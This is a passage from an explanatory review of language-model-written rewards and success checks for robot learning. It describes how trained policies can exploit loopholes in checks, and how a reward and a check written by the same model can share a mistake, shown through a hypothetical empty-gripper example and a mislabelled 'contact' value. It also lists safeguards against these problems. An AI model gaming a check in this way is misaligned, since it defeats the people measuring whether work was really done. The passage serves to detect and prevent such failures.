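Episode agreement matters most to an engineer comparing success rates. The two checks agreed on 95.9% of the 900 attempts, which leaves about 37 with different verdicts. All of these came from five of the 18 tasks, where the checks disagreed on about 15% of attempts. The checks agreed on every attempt at the other 13 tasks. An engineer with one new task can't know in advance which group it belongs to.

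All 900 attempts came from a policy that had not trained on the written checks, so nothing had pushed it towards situations that a check wrongly accepts. The near-perfect figure for unsuccessful moments may not hold for a policy that has trained on the checks, because it will have had thousands of chances to find such situations.

The paper's main experiment partly tests this. After three rounds of training on model-written checks, the robot models were scored on complete kitchen tasks using the official check. On tasks not used in training, success rose from 3.5% to 6.1% for one model and from 6.0% to 7.1% for another. Some of what the robots learned from the model-written checks therefore also satisfied the official one, but gains this small can't rule out loopholes in individual checks.

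Judging success from images was less reliable in another of the paper's tests. A general vision-language model checked three camera views at regular intervals to determine whether the current step was complete. Its false-success rate was 17.7%, compared with 3.3% for a small network trained to recognise completion.

### When the reward and the check share a mistake

If the same model writes the reward and the check, both may contain the same mistake, and comparing them would not reveal it. Suppose the model uses the gripper's position wherever it should use the block's in the block task. The reward rises as the gripper approaches the target, the check passes when it arrives, and the robot learns to hold an empty gripper there.

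In 100 hypothetical test episodes, the gripper reaches the target 80 times. The return is +30 in each of those 80 episodes and −10 in each of the other 20. The arm happens to bring the block along in four of the 80.

| Success check | Success rate | Correlation r |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the same model | 80% | 1.00 |
| Correct check on the block's position | 4% | 0.10 |

With the faulty check, every test that compares return with success gives a reassuring result, because the return and the success rate are both high and the ranking is perfect. A search like Eureka's would worsen the problem by selecting the rewards that most reliably bring the empty gripper to the target.

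If the success check had used the same formula as GPT-4's flawed reward for turning an object, it would have counted some perfectly turned objects as failures, and the correlation would still have looked fine.

A video judge can inherit an error too if it sees the reward's own numbers. RDA's instructions tell GPT-5 to support its scores with both images and reward values. In the rewritten package reward, the value named "contact" doesn't measure touch. It depends mainly on how far the hand is from the centre of the box's rear face:

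| Position of the hand | "Contact" value |
|---|---|
| Touching the centre of the rear face | 0.98 |
| Hovering 5 cm behind the centre | 0.77 |
| Touching the face 20 cm to one side | 0.36 |

A robot with both palms flat on the box, 40 cm apart, would therefore get a lower reward for pushing than one that leaned on the box with its torso while its hands hovered near the centre. A judge that relied on the reward value would rate the second robot's contact higher. GPT-4.1's final ratings avoid this problem because its input did not include the reward values.

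*SEES* measures errors in the checks but not errors that the checks share with a separately written reward. It uses the check as the reward during training, so any false success receives the full reward. How often a model makes the same mistake in both a check and a separate reward is still an open question.

### Practical safeguards

The easiest precaution is to test the check before any training. An engineer can place the block at the target by hand in the simulator, then set up cases that should fail, such as an empty gripper at the target or a block 6 cm away. This would immediately reveal the gripper mistake above. The comparison in *SEES* is a much larger version of this test, but it requires an official check.

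Two rules in *SEES* guard against common false successes. Its checks must hold for three steps in a row, which rejects some cases where an object only flies past the target. It also discards any starting position that already passes the check. This second rule would have removed the lucky starts that may explain Yuan and Huang's lowest success rates on PickAndPlace. *SEES* doesn't test how much either rule contributes.

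Another safeguard is to keep one measure out of training and selection and use it only for the final grade. Cardenoso and Caarls did this with their human-written measures, and *SEES* did it with the official check on complete tasks. A person or a different model should write this measure, preferably without seeing the reward code. Lee and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 as their grader to reduce the bias of having GPT-5 grade its own work, but they didn't test whether this helped. Two models can still misread a vague instruction in the same way, so a clearer instruction may help more than a second model.

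Asking for safe behaviour in the first prompt may also help. Lee and colleagues cite a follow-up to Eureka in which this made the rewards harder to exploit. If the robot will handle real objects, the engineer should also record contact forces, drops and collisions, because a success rate does not measure them.

Finally, someone should watch a random sample of the episodes that the trained policy passed. If the first 20 are all genuine successes, the share of false successes could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. After 60 genuine successes, that limit falls to 5%. Fetch episodes last two seconds, so watching 60 takes two minutes.
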